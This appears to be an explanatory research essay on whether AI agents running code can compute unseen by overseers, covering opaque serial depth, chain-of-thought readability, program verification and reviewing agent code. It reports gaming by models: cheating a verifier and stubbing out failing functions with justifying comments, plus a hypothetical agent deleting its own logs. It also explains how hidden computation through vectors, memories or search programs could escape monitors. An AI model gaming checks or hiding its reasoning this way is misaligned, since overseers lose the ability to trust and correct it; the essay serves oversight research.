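The transcripts suggest that Qwen chooses what to compute and interprets the results, while Python does the searching and testing. In one, Qwen reasons in prose to turn a geometry problem into an equation, then has Python search through pairs of whole numbers for a solution. In another, it guesses the answer from a simple case, uses Python to test the guess numerically on more cases, and then looks for a proof.

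*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get large enough. The Tower of Hanoi requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) repeated the tests on four models, with and without tools. With nine disks, which take at least 511 moves, none of the models could solve the puzzle in text, and simulating code in text didn't help. When Python ran the models' code, all four solved it every time, even with 13 disks and 8,191 moves.

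On a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, the same models failed every time there were three or more checkers on each side, whether or not they could use Python. The smallest of these puzzles takes only 15 moves, and a short search program can solve it. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so the models had probably seen many solutions to it. The test is small, with only five runs per setting, but it suggests that a model has to specify a procedure correctly before running it helps.

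The larger studies support the same conclusion. In Tong and colleagues' tests, 70% of the failures with code execution came from programs that ran without trouble but produced a wrong result. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. In *ToolMATH* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems fell as the number of logical steps rose, even when the models had all the right tools. The models still had to choose a tool for each step and connect the results.

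The experiments suggest that exact procedures move into tools, while the model still frames the problem and interprets the output. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second. In almost every test, the researchers chose the problem, stated it clearly and had software grade the answer, so the model never had to decide which problem was worth solving and seldom had to judge a result that had no exact check. None of the studies looked at the sort of planning that worries safety researchers, such as sabotaging a project without being noticed. Some parts of such a plan, like searching a large codebase for a weakness, resemble the tasks that moved easily into code, but we can only guess whether the rest would stay in prose.

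Training can also change when a model switches from prose to code. Lin and Xu rewarded correct solutions slightly more if they called Python early. On one set of competition problems, the model's first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into its response to about 1,000, and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed the same, so how much prose a model writes before it turns to code is partly a habit that developers can change without making the model worse at the task.

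## Does running code increase how much a model can compute unseen?

The most developed measure of hidden computation gives the same figure for a model with or without a programming tool, even though running code took models from near-guessing to near-perfect accuracy on long calculations in the experiments above. The figure stays the same because the measure excludes the computer that runs the code. If we include the computer, a three-line program can raise the figure more than a thousandfold.

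The measure is opaque serial depth, the longest stretch of computation between readable steps. Anyone who calculates it has to decide how to count steps, which ones are readable, and where the system ends.

### Counting the steps in a forward pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the serial work in a forward pass by circuit depth, which is the number of simple operations, or gates, on the longest path through an equivalent circuit. They use this instead of counting layers because "layer" has no exact definition. An attention layer involves more steps in sequence than a plain linear one, and engineers may or may not count the operations that rescale numbers between layers. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding them or picking the larger, or apply a simple function to one number. Since a gate has at most two inputs, adding eight numbers takes three levels of gates, and adding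 *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step, because the multiplications happen in parallel), adds the results (two steps), and replaces a negative sum with zero (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

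Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest one. They exclude circuits of enormous size, because a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would otherwise make almost anything look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. These are their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

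| Model | Layers | Depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

That is roughly 170 to 190 steps per layer. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model.

A model that writes a chain of thought runs its network once per token, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the forward passes into one large circuit in which each pass feeds the later ones. They mark certain points in the circuit as readable, always including the overall input and output. From each readable point they trace the computation backwards, stopping wherever they reach another readable point. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch.

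If every written token counts as readable, no stretch of unseen computation is longer than one forward pass. Gemma 3 27B could perform up to 11.7 million sequential steps while writing a thousand tokens, but its opaque serial depth would still be at most 11,662.

### Deciding what is readable

Whoever uses the measure chooses which points to mark, and there is no precise definition of readability to guide the choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests.

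One test is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of the point alone. Researchers set up a situation in which they know the truth, such as whether they slipped a hint into the prompt, and check whether a reader, usually another language model, can tell. In a tougher version, they look for questions the reader gets wrong, for example by instructing the model to hide something from a monitor while it works on a task it can't do without a chain of thought.

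The other test is what training rewarded. If developers trained the model to imitate human writing or please human raters at that point, what it writes there should mean roughly what it appears to mean. There is less reason to expect this as other incentives grow, such as rewards for solving hard problems. Researchers can check by paraphrasing the model's reasoning. If the model relied on the ordinary meaning of its words, it should perform about as well with the paraphrase.

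The choice can change the result enormously, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma illustrates. Most language models write one token after another, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Each revision passes on the current tokens together with a set of vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a depth of at most 608,016 if the state passed between revisions is unreadable, and 23,571 if it is readable. The bound for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma adapts is 21,235. (The largest figure assumes 48 revisions. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

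To test which marking was fair, Engels and colleagues cut down the vectors so that each carried information about only a few likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most tokens above a probability threshold were guesses at the final text, at the same position or close by. The researchers take these results as evidence for the lower figure, but warn that a model with a different design or training might not pass the same test.

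Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, count DiffusionGemma as deep anyway, because they judge a model by how developers built and trained it, not by how well researchers can decode it afterwards. They expect such decoding to become less effective as models grow.

### The Redwood version

Sheffield and colleagues started from the second test and turned it into rules that a company could apply before it trains a model. They call a point in the computation "natural-language-rooted", and count it as readable, if it meets these conditions:

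- The model began with pretraining on material that people can understand, and the point originally produced samples of such material.
- Practically all the tokens it can produce got their meanings from that pretraining. A few special markers, such as one for the end of a text, are allowed if people gave each a clear meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as an encoding of its internal vectors.
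- Training doesn't adjust the model by sending error signals backwards through the tokens, as it does through the network's internal layers.

Under the rules, a program counts as readable whether or not anyone can follow it, because material that people can understand includes code and JSON, the structured text format that many tool calls use. A chain of thought that later training has turned into gibberish also counts. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible, but a company couldn't know before training whether a model would meet that requirement. The requirement would also encourage companies to train models to write reasoning that looks clean, which might make the reasoning less honest.

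Their gates are also more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One gate can compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. More powerful gates shorten the paths through a circuit, so figures from the two methods can't be compared directly. For example, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 by this method, compared with 4,490 by the other.

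For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of products. Each layer does this several times over lists whose length depends on *d*, and also over the text, which accounts for the logarithms.

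A hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 (2¹³) numbers and a text of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens would need 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps per layer. Its forward pass would therefore have a depth of 60 × 89 = 5,340. Doubling the text would add only 60 steps. Among open-weight models with a readable chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

The paper applies the measure to whole AI systems as well as single models. The system includes an agent's stored memories, its summaries of earlier conversation, and other agents it communicates with in a swarm, but not a person or computer that the model reaches through tool calls. The paper gives this exclusion only one sentence, but it determines whether running code increases how much an agent can compute unseen.

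### A million squarings, counted three ways

Suppose the 60-layer model has a programming tool, and a user asks it for the result of the million squarings in the earlier example. The modulus *N* has to be large. If *N* were 187, one gate could map the starting number straight to the millionth value, because a gate can compute any function of numbers that small. The user also has to supply *N* and the starting number as inputs, because if they were fixed in advance, even the shallowest circuit could have the answer built in.

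An *N* of 2,048 bits fills 64 blocks of 32 bits. Each block of a new remainder can depend on all 64 blocks of the previous one, and two-input gates need at least six levels to combine 64 blocks. A circuit that does the squarings one after another is therefore at least six million levels deep.

This assumes that a much shallower circuit doesn't exist, which nobody has proved. Rivest and colleagues expected parallel hardware to save at most a little time within each squaring. Cryptographers now rely on a conjecture that the squarings have no fast shortcut. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states it as the Sequential Squaring Assumption. If the conjecture is wrong, the figure of six million could be a large overestimate.

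| How we count | Longest unreadable stretch | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Computer outside the system | One forward pass | 5,340 |
| Computer inside, only the code and the answer readable | The whole program | At least 6 million |
| Computer inside, every remainder printed and readable | One forward pass | 5,340 |

If we treat the computer as outside the system, the program is an output of the system and the printed answer is a new input. The depth is then the same as for the model alone, however many squarings the program does.

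If the computer is counted as part of the system, the longest unreadable stretch begins where the code ends and runs through the entire loop, so it is more than 1,100 times as long as a forward pass. Under a strict reading of the Redwood rules, the printed answer is also unreadable, because it comes from an interpreter rather than a pretrained model. The stretch therefore continues through the forward pass that processes the answer, but that adds only 5,340 more. An interpreter that keeps its variables between tool calls could produce a bigger increase, because one program could then continue another's hidden work.

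If the program prints every remainder and we accept the printouts as readable, only one squaring separates each readable point from the next. A circuit can do one squaring in far fewer than 5,340 levels, because much of the arithmetic in a squaring can run in parallel. The longest stretch between readable points is then again the model's own forward pass. Counting this way requires the more flexible approach of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the user chooses what to mark as readable.

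### Should the computer count?

One reason to leave the computer out of the measure is that including it would make the measure of little use for comparing models. A processor that does three billion sequential operations a second does about ten trillion in an hour, so the depth of an agent that can run any command would mostly reflect the time limit on those commands. A 60-layer transformer would look much the same as a model that reasons in hidden vectors for thousands of steps, and Sheffield and colleagues want the measure to distinguish the two.

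The squaring loop is also a very small computation, despite its depth. A million squarings of a 2,048-bit number take roughly 12 billion multiplications of 32-bit blocks. A model with 100 billion active parameters does more arithmetic than that to produce a single token. Such a loop seems unlikely to contain a secret plan.

Sheffield and colleagues make a similar argument about part of a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers in every layer. This adds about 200 to the depth of each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Each of these calculations takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing learned in training, so Sheffield and colleagues think it clearly can't support dangerous hidden reasoning. They regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition and suggest a better measure might give less weight to paths with little computing.

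But that argument covers only small, fixed procedures. An agent can also write a program that searches through millions of possible action sequences, or one that downloads and runs a neural network. The second program might be only a few lines long, but most of the work would happen in the network's hidden layers, which is the sort of computation the measure is supposed to track. The Redwood definition counts communicating agents as part of the system, so a network that an agent starts from a script should presumably count too, though the sentence about tool calls doesn't settle this. It would make more sense to draw the boundary based on what is running than on how the model accessed it.

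Leaving the computer out also means that a low opaque serial depth is no longer reassuring once a model can run programs, because the model may be able to do a lot of serial work without writing it down. Under the Redwood convention, the models that Koplow and colleagues tested had the same depth with code as without it, even though they solved far more problems with code.

5,340 is a reasonable figure for how much the network can compute between one token and the next, but a poor measure of what the whole agent can do unseen. Treating the computer as part of the system gives a more accurate count of the serial steps between readable points, although that count doesn't distinguish a harmless loop from an equally long search for an attack. An overseer would do better with the network's depth and a separate account of which programs the agent may run and what it must log.

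Printing every intermediate value brings the depth back down to 5,340, but this is only a partial remedy. Although another program could check a million remainders of this size, no person would read them all, and anyone who did would learn almost nothing about why the agent wanted the answer.

### Readable values and hidden methods

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their measure. A readable point gives a snapshot of the computation, but a series of snapshots may not show how the model got from one to the next. For example, if one draft from a diffusion model contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model's best guess changed, but not why.

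*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the list up to 14 to get 42. But the list doesn't explain how the program found 42, because it doesn't contain the formula. The program could also work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Or it could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. The stored list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

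Levy and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning may also be a store of intermediate results whose real use differs from their apparent meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about today's language models, because these models learned from human reasoning and often write out their method along with their results. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure this advantage, so two systems with equal depths may differ greatly in how much a reader can learn from them. Engels and colleagues similarly distinguish "variable transparency", whether we understand snapshots of the process, from "algorithmic transparency", whether we can reconstruct the process from those snapshots.

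The squaring program's code shows how the remainders are computed, but not what they are. A printout would list them without explaining the method, and an overseer who already has the code would gain little from it except a way to check the arithmetic. For this kind of computation, the code and final answer may therefore be more useful to a reader than a complete list of intermediate values, even though the list scores better on the measure.

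### Notes, messages and memories

Agents also pass information to later runs of the same model and to other agents. In general, this adds to the depth only when they pass unreadable data instead of text.

If an agent writes notes in ordinary text and reads them back the next day, people can read those notes too, so the longest hidden stretch of computation is still one forward pass. The same applies when it replaces a long conversation with a written summary or sends a written message to another agent. After a year of writing and reading notes, the hypothetical 60-layer model would still have a depth of 5,340.

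Now suppose the model stores internal vectors instead of text. In each round, it loads the vectors from an earlier run, works on them for one forward pass and saves new ones. After 100 rounds, the latest memory could depend on 534,000 sequential steps with no readable point between them. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, has the same effect. In it, a model feeds its final internal vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of one forward pass.

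COCONUT's depth stops growing when the model answers, but a persistent memory can keep accumulating hidden work from one query to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no limit based on the number of layers, the width of the network or the length of the text applies to this work. Counting how often the system runs the model or writes to the memory would give a limit, but they think it would usually be too high to reassure anyone. Sheffield and colleagues measure the longest chain of unreadable memories. They also mention a more lenient version that would ignore very slow loops, such as one step per day or week, because they consider fast loops more worrying.

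Whether something counts as text doesn't depend on who can read it. When OpenAI's Codex shortens a long conversation, it keeps an encrypted item that users can't open. If that item contains ordinary text, it would add nothing to the depth. If it contains internal vectors, a series of them could form a chain.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses one important change. Suppose a group of models each reason for thousands of steps in hidden vectors and send each other written messages, and their developer then lets them exchange vectors directly. This adds little to the longest path, because each model's depth is already very large and the models work side by side. But it turns a group that people could at least partly follow into one big unreadable system. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that connecting such models this way could be very easy once they exist.

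Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds a second figure to catch this case, the total arithmetic done by any group of models that interact without readable text between them. A thousand linked models working for the same time as one would have roughly the same depth but a thousand times the hidden arithmetic. The proposal also asks companies to disclose directly whether their agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of each other's caches, where a transformer keeps its internal results for text it has already processed. Sharing caches could allow a lot of hidden communication with only a small increase in depth.

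### Code that changes the model

An agent's code can also change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Agents may write training software for future models, produce the training data, or look for a "steering vector", which engineers add to a model's internal activity to alter its behaviour. The result of such a program is a change in how the model, or its successor, processes everything it reads, rather than more text for it to read.

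Sheffield and colleagues don't count this as additional depth as long as something readable comes in between, such as the code a model writes to find a steering vector. They would count an architecture that sent the model's internal vectors straight into its weights. They also count methods that adjust the weights repeatedly while the model works on a single task, because the weights could then carry hidden results from one step to the next. They don't count ordinary training between tasks, because they regard it as a process the company runs on the model from outside.

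This is harder to accept than the treatment of the squaring program, whose code determines the answer exactly and which anyone can rerun to see the steps. A training script may be just as short and clear, but its effect on the model depends on the data and on billions of weights that nobody can read. An overseer could understand every line of the script and still be unable to predict how the model will behave after it runs.

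## Is a program as readable as a written train of thought?

Suppose an agent is running out of disk space. It writes "I'll clear out some old logs" in its chain of thought, and then runs this:

```python
for f in Path("/var/log/agent").iterdir():
    if f.stat().st_mtime < time.time() - 3600: f.unlink()
```

The code is more specific than the sentence, which could describe many different actions. It deletes every file in that folder that hasn't changed in the past hour. A reader can now tell that "old" meant unchanged for an hour and that "some logs" meant most of the agent's own activity records. But the code doesn't show whether the agent wanted to free disk space or get rid of the records.

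### What an overseer gains from code

The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, and the program that ran produced the result. Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought may not have produced the answer that follows it. An overseer who distrusts a program can run it again, try other inputs, print the values it computes, or change a line to see the effect. For example, replacing the deletion in the script above with a print command would list the files the script would have removed.

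A program's meaning is exact for the computer, but people can still misread it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation introduced 19 known faults, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also updated a list of files. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust omits the equivalent line from the version that users get. The list was therefore not updated in that version, and a feature broke for users while it still worked for developers.

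Tests catch many mistakes of this kind, but only on the inputs someone tries. A program verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with a reward based partly on a verifier's results. The share of new tasks for which the models wrote verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. The researchers also had to block models from cheating by making the verifier assume what it was supposed to prove.

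If a verifier has confirmed that a program meets its specification, an overseer can read the specification instead of the code. But someone still has to write a specification that captures what people want, and the throwaway scripts that agents routinely run rarely have one.

### What a long run will do

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can work out from source code. It applies to any question about what programs do, rather than what their text looks like, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program.

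No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain password. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, sealed off from everything else, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The same argument works for "ever deletes a backup" and "ever contacts another computer".

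Even a very short program can be hard to predict. Consider one that goes through the whole numbers *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each, it adds up the divisors of *n* and compares the total with

*H* + e^*H* × ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

It stops if the total ever exceeds the formula's value. For *n* = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12 and the formula gives about 12.8, so the program continues. A programmer could write this in half a dozen lines. But Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that, given precise enough arithmetic, the program runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function that encodes the prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. We now know that the program never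 stops. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an overseer from understanding a particular program, and the log-deleting script's behavior is easy to predict. A checker can also be useful even if it rejects some harmless programs, as Rust's compiler does by rejecting ordinary programs unless it can show that they are free of certain memory errors. (Programmers can bypass some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code.) A company could likewise run only the agent programs it can analyze, or block network access so that it doesn't matter whether a program would try to contact another computer.

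Reading the chain of thought doesn't avoid the theorem's limit either. It may show why the model wrote the program, but the model has no general way to predict what the program will do.

### The specification argument

A defender of the readable-thinking argument could reply that offloading doesn't hide any planning, because the model has to plan before it can write the program. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

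1. A program does only what its text and inputs determine.
2. The model must write that text before the program can run.
3. Therefore, any planning that the program carries out has already appeared where an overseer can read it.

This works well for a sorting routine. The specification is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A reader who knows this knows everything that matters about the result, for a list of any length, and doesn't need to follow the comparisons and swaps. Even here, the specification has to be complete. If it required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

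The argument is weaker for a general search procedure. Suppose an agent can give a server twelve different commands, and it writes a program that tries sequences of eight commands on a simulated server until one sequence meets some condition. There are about 430 million such sequences. The program may be only thirty lines long, and a reader can see the available commands and the condition. But the choice and order of the commands, which most people would call the plan, come from the search. That sequence may never have been part of the model's reasoning before the program printed it. Even if all eight commands are ordinary, the reader may not see why they work together.

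The condition itself may or may not be revealing. "The alarm is off and the file has left the building's network" would alert most readers, but a function called `score` that adds up numbers from a data file would need more investigation.

The argument is weakest for a program that trains a neural network. As a standard exercise, students train a network to recognize handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. With one hidden layer of 128 units, the network has 101,770 adjustable numbers, and the training script fits on half a page. A reader can see the training images, the layers and the measure of error that training reduces, and can print all the numbers afterwards, but none of this explains how the trained network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

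Now suppose the data consists of messages and people's replies to them, and the network learns to predict which messages will persuade someone. The script would look much the same. The agent could then consult the network before sending each message, and its chain of thought might contain only "use option 3, which scored highest".

The first two steps of the argument are sound, but the third doesn't follow from them. A program's text and inputs determine its result, but a reader may have no way to work out that result except by running the program. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a program's immediate aim usually has to appear in it in some form, because a search needs a condition to look for and training needs something to improve. An overseer can examine that aim but may not be able to tell the purpose behind it. A program that searches software for security flaws can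 be identical whether its author means to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Thinner reasoning around the code

If a program's code doesn't show its purpose, an overseer has to look for it in the surrounding text. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found signs that this text gets worse when models can run programs. They call the problem tool-induced myopia, in which a model narrows its reasoning to whatever the tool can compute.

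One of their examples asks for the smallest value of

*a*/(*b*³+4) + *b*/(*c*³+4) + *c*/(*d*³+4) + *d*/(*a*³+4),

where the four numbers are at least zero and add up to 4. Without tools, a model looked for points where the minimum could lie, first inside the allowed region and then on its boundary, and arrived at 2/3. With a Python interpreter, the model tried out some patterns and random values, found nothing below 2/3, and gave that as the minimum. The answer is right, but random trials can't rule out a smaller value that they happened to miss.

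To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assembled PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems. A language model had judged that Python would help with each problem but couldn't solve it alone. The researchers gave 1,000 of the problems to seven models, with and without an interpreter. Besides checking the answers, they looked at the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was correct, in three ways:

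- A judge model, GPT-5, compared the solutions written with and without the interpreter and chose the one with deeper reasoning and fewer errors.
- The same judge counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.
- A smaller network, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, looked for faulty steps.

| Model | Correct answers, without → with code (%) | Reference steps missing, without → with code (%) | Comparisons won by the version with code (%) |
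|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 |

Every model left out more of the reference steps with an interpreter, but the differences are small, from less than one percentage point to five. In the direct comparisons, the judge preferred the reasoning without code for five models and with code for the other two, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained the most in accuracy. Some of the extra missing steps may come from harder problems that a model could solve only with code, and a valid solution can differ from the reference. The average score from the step-checking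 network fell from 76.7 to 71.1, but this is weak evidence because the network also rated GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning far above GPT-5's.

In most models, unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions also became more common with code, even when the model reached the right answer both with and without it. The gap in reasoning quality generally widened as models made more tool calls, but the calls may not be the cause, since harder problems may both require more calls and lead to more shortcuts. The length and complexity of the code were not consistently related to the number of missing steps.

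The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as suspicious, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54% of them. The rate among all solutions is presumably much lower, since these were the worst cases. Weaker models often used telltale phrases such as "one numerically finds". GPT-5 tended to substitute the program's output for the missing argument without comment, which would be harder for a monitor to notice.

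Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence reminding the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by reasoning. This raised its win rate in comparisons from 45.6% to 52.7%, but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, which cancelled most of the benefit of having the interpreter. The second used pairs of solutions to train the model to prefer a well-reasoned solution over one that relied too heavily on code. The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons, got 27.6% of answers right, and left out fewer reference steps than GPT-4.1 without tools. The step-checking network scored the model lower with either remedy than with neither.

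The study covered only mathematics, and it graded solutions written for a reader, which may leave out reasoning that appears in the model's chain of thought. Still, it shows that a model can give a correct answer and working code but leave a gap in its explanation, and that training can narrow this gap without making the model less accurate.

### How readable is the code that agents write?

Line by line, agents' code is fairly easy to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from 591 sets of changes that three coding agents proposed to software projects. An automatic tool sorted the files' language features into six levels, modelled on the levels used for human languages. More than 90% of the features belonged to the two lowest levels and fewer than 1% to the highest, much as in code written by people.

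The trouble is more with the amount of code and its organization. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Both problems usually got worse as the programs grew. Asking for cleaner code improved the agents' initial programs but did not slow the decline.

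Reinforcement learning could make code less readable, because it rewards a model for results, and a program can pass every test and still be hard to read. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Kadam describes research showing that some common training methods lengthen models' responses, but none of it examined code quality, and Kadam knows of no study that measures whether long reasoning leads to long code. In Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models, more capable models wrote more maintainable code. This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning simply makes code less readable, but the models also differ in many other ways.

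Rewarding readability directly also has problems. Kadam found cases where models rewarded on one automatic quality score learned to write trivial code. In another test, models revised their programs in response to warnings from an automatic code analyzer. The revised code drew fewer warnings, but a judge model rated it lower for every model tested.

People may also understand less of a program if they didn't write it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files, and others with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. The students couldn't look at the full code while answering, so the questions partly tested memory.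 Agent users understood more when the agent had written simpler code, and less when they had accepted its edits automatically.

Reviewers seem to treat agents' code differently as well. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on code by people were attempts to understand it, such as questions about the author's intentions, compared with 17% of their comments on agents' code. The agents' code may have been clearer, or the reviewers may have seen less point in asking.

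The translation of Bun shows how much code there can be to read. Excluding comments, the original was 535,496 lines long. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and at their fastest they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The project took 11 days, and the finished change added just over a million lines. A person who spent five seconds on each new line would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to read them all.

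Sumner, who works at Anthropic, read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other checks. At least two further copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of work. They saw the changes but none of the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The result also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make well over a million checks on some systems. These were unusually good conditions, because the old program served as a detailed specification for the new one. An agent that builds something new usually has no existing program to compare its code against.

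One episode suggests that prose remains useful to reviewers even inside code. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and Claude stopped doing both within hours. A model could also respond to such a rule by keeping the workaround and omitting the comment, and reviewers would then lose the clue that exposed it.

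### Checking instead of reading

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that reliably verifying a coding agent's work is now harder than producing it, and that every automatic check only approximates what people want. Mathematics comes closest to an exception, because a computer can check a complete formal proof without anyone reading it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from fixed logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on the author being careful or honest. *Formalizing inverse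 problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes this as moving trust from individual proofs to one piece of shared infrastructure.

People still have to check the statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can have a valid proof.

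Some statements are very long. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to state that theorem take up about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper.

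Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the advantage of a short theorem statement that experts had already vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them. None of these checks required anyone to trust Claude, whereas an overseer who reads a chain of thought always has to consider whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

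However, a proof can be checked without helping anyone understand why the result is true. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof came without a paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge did not think he could produce anything readable. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof and look forward to work that will explain its new ideas.

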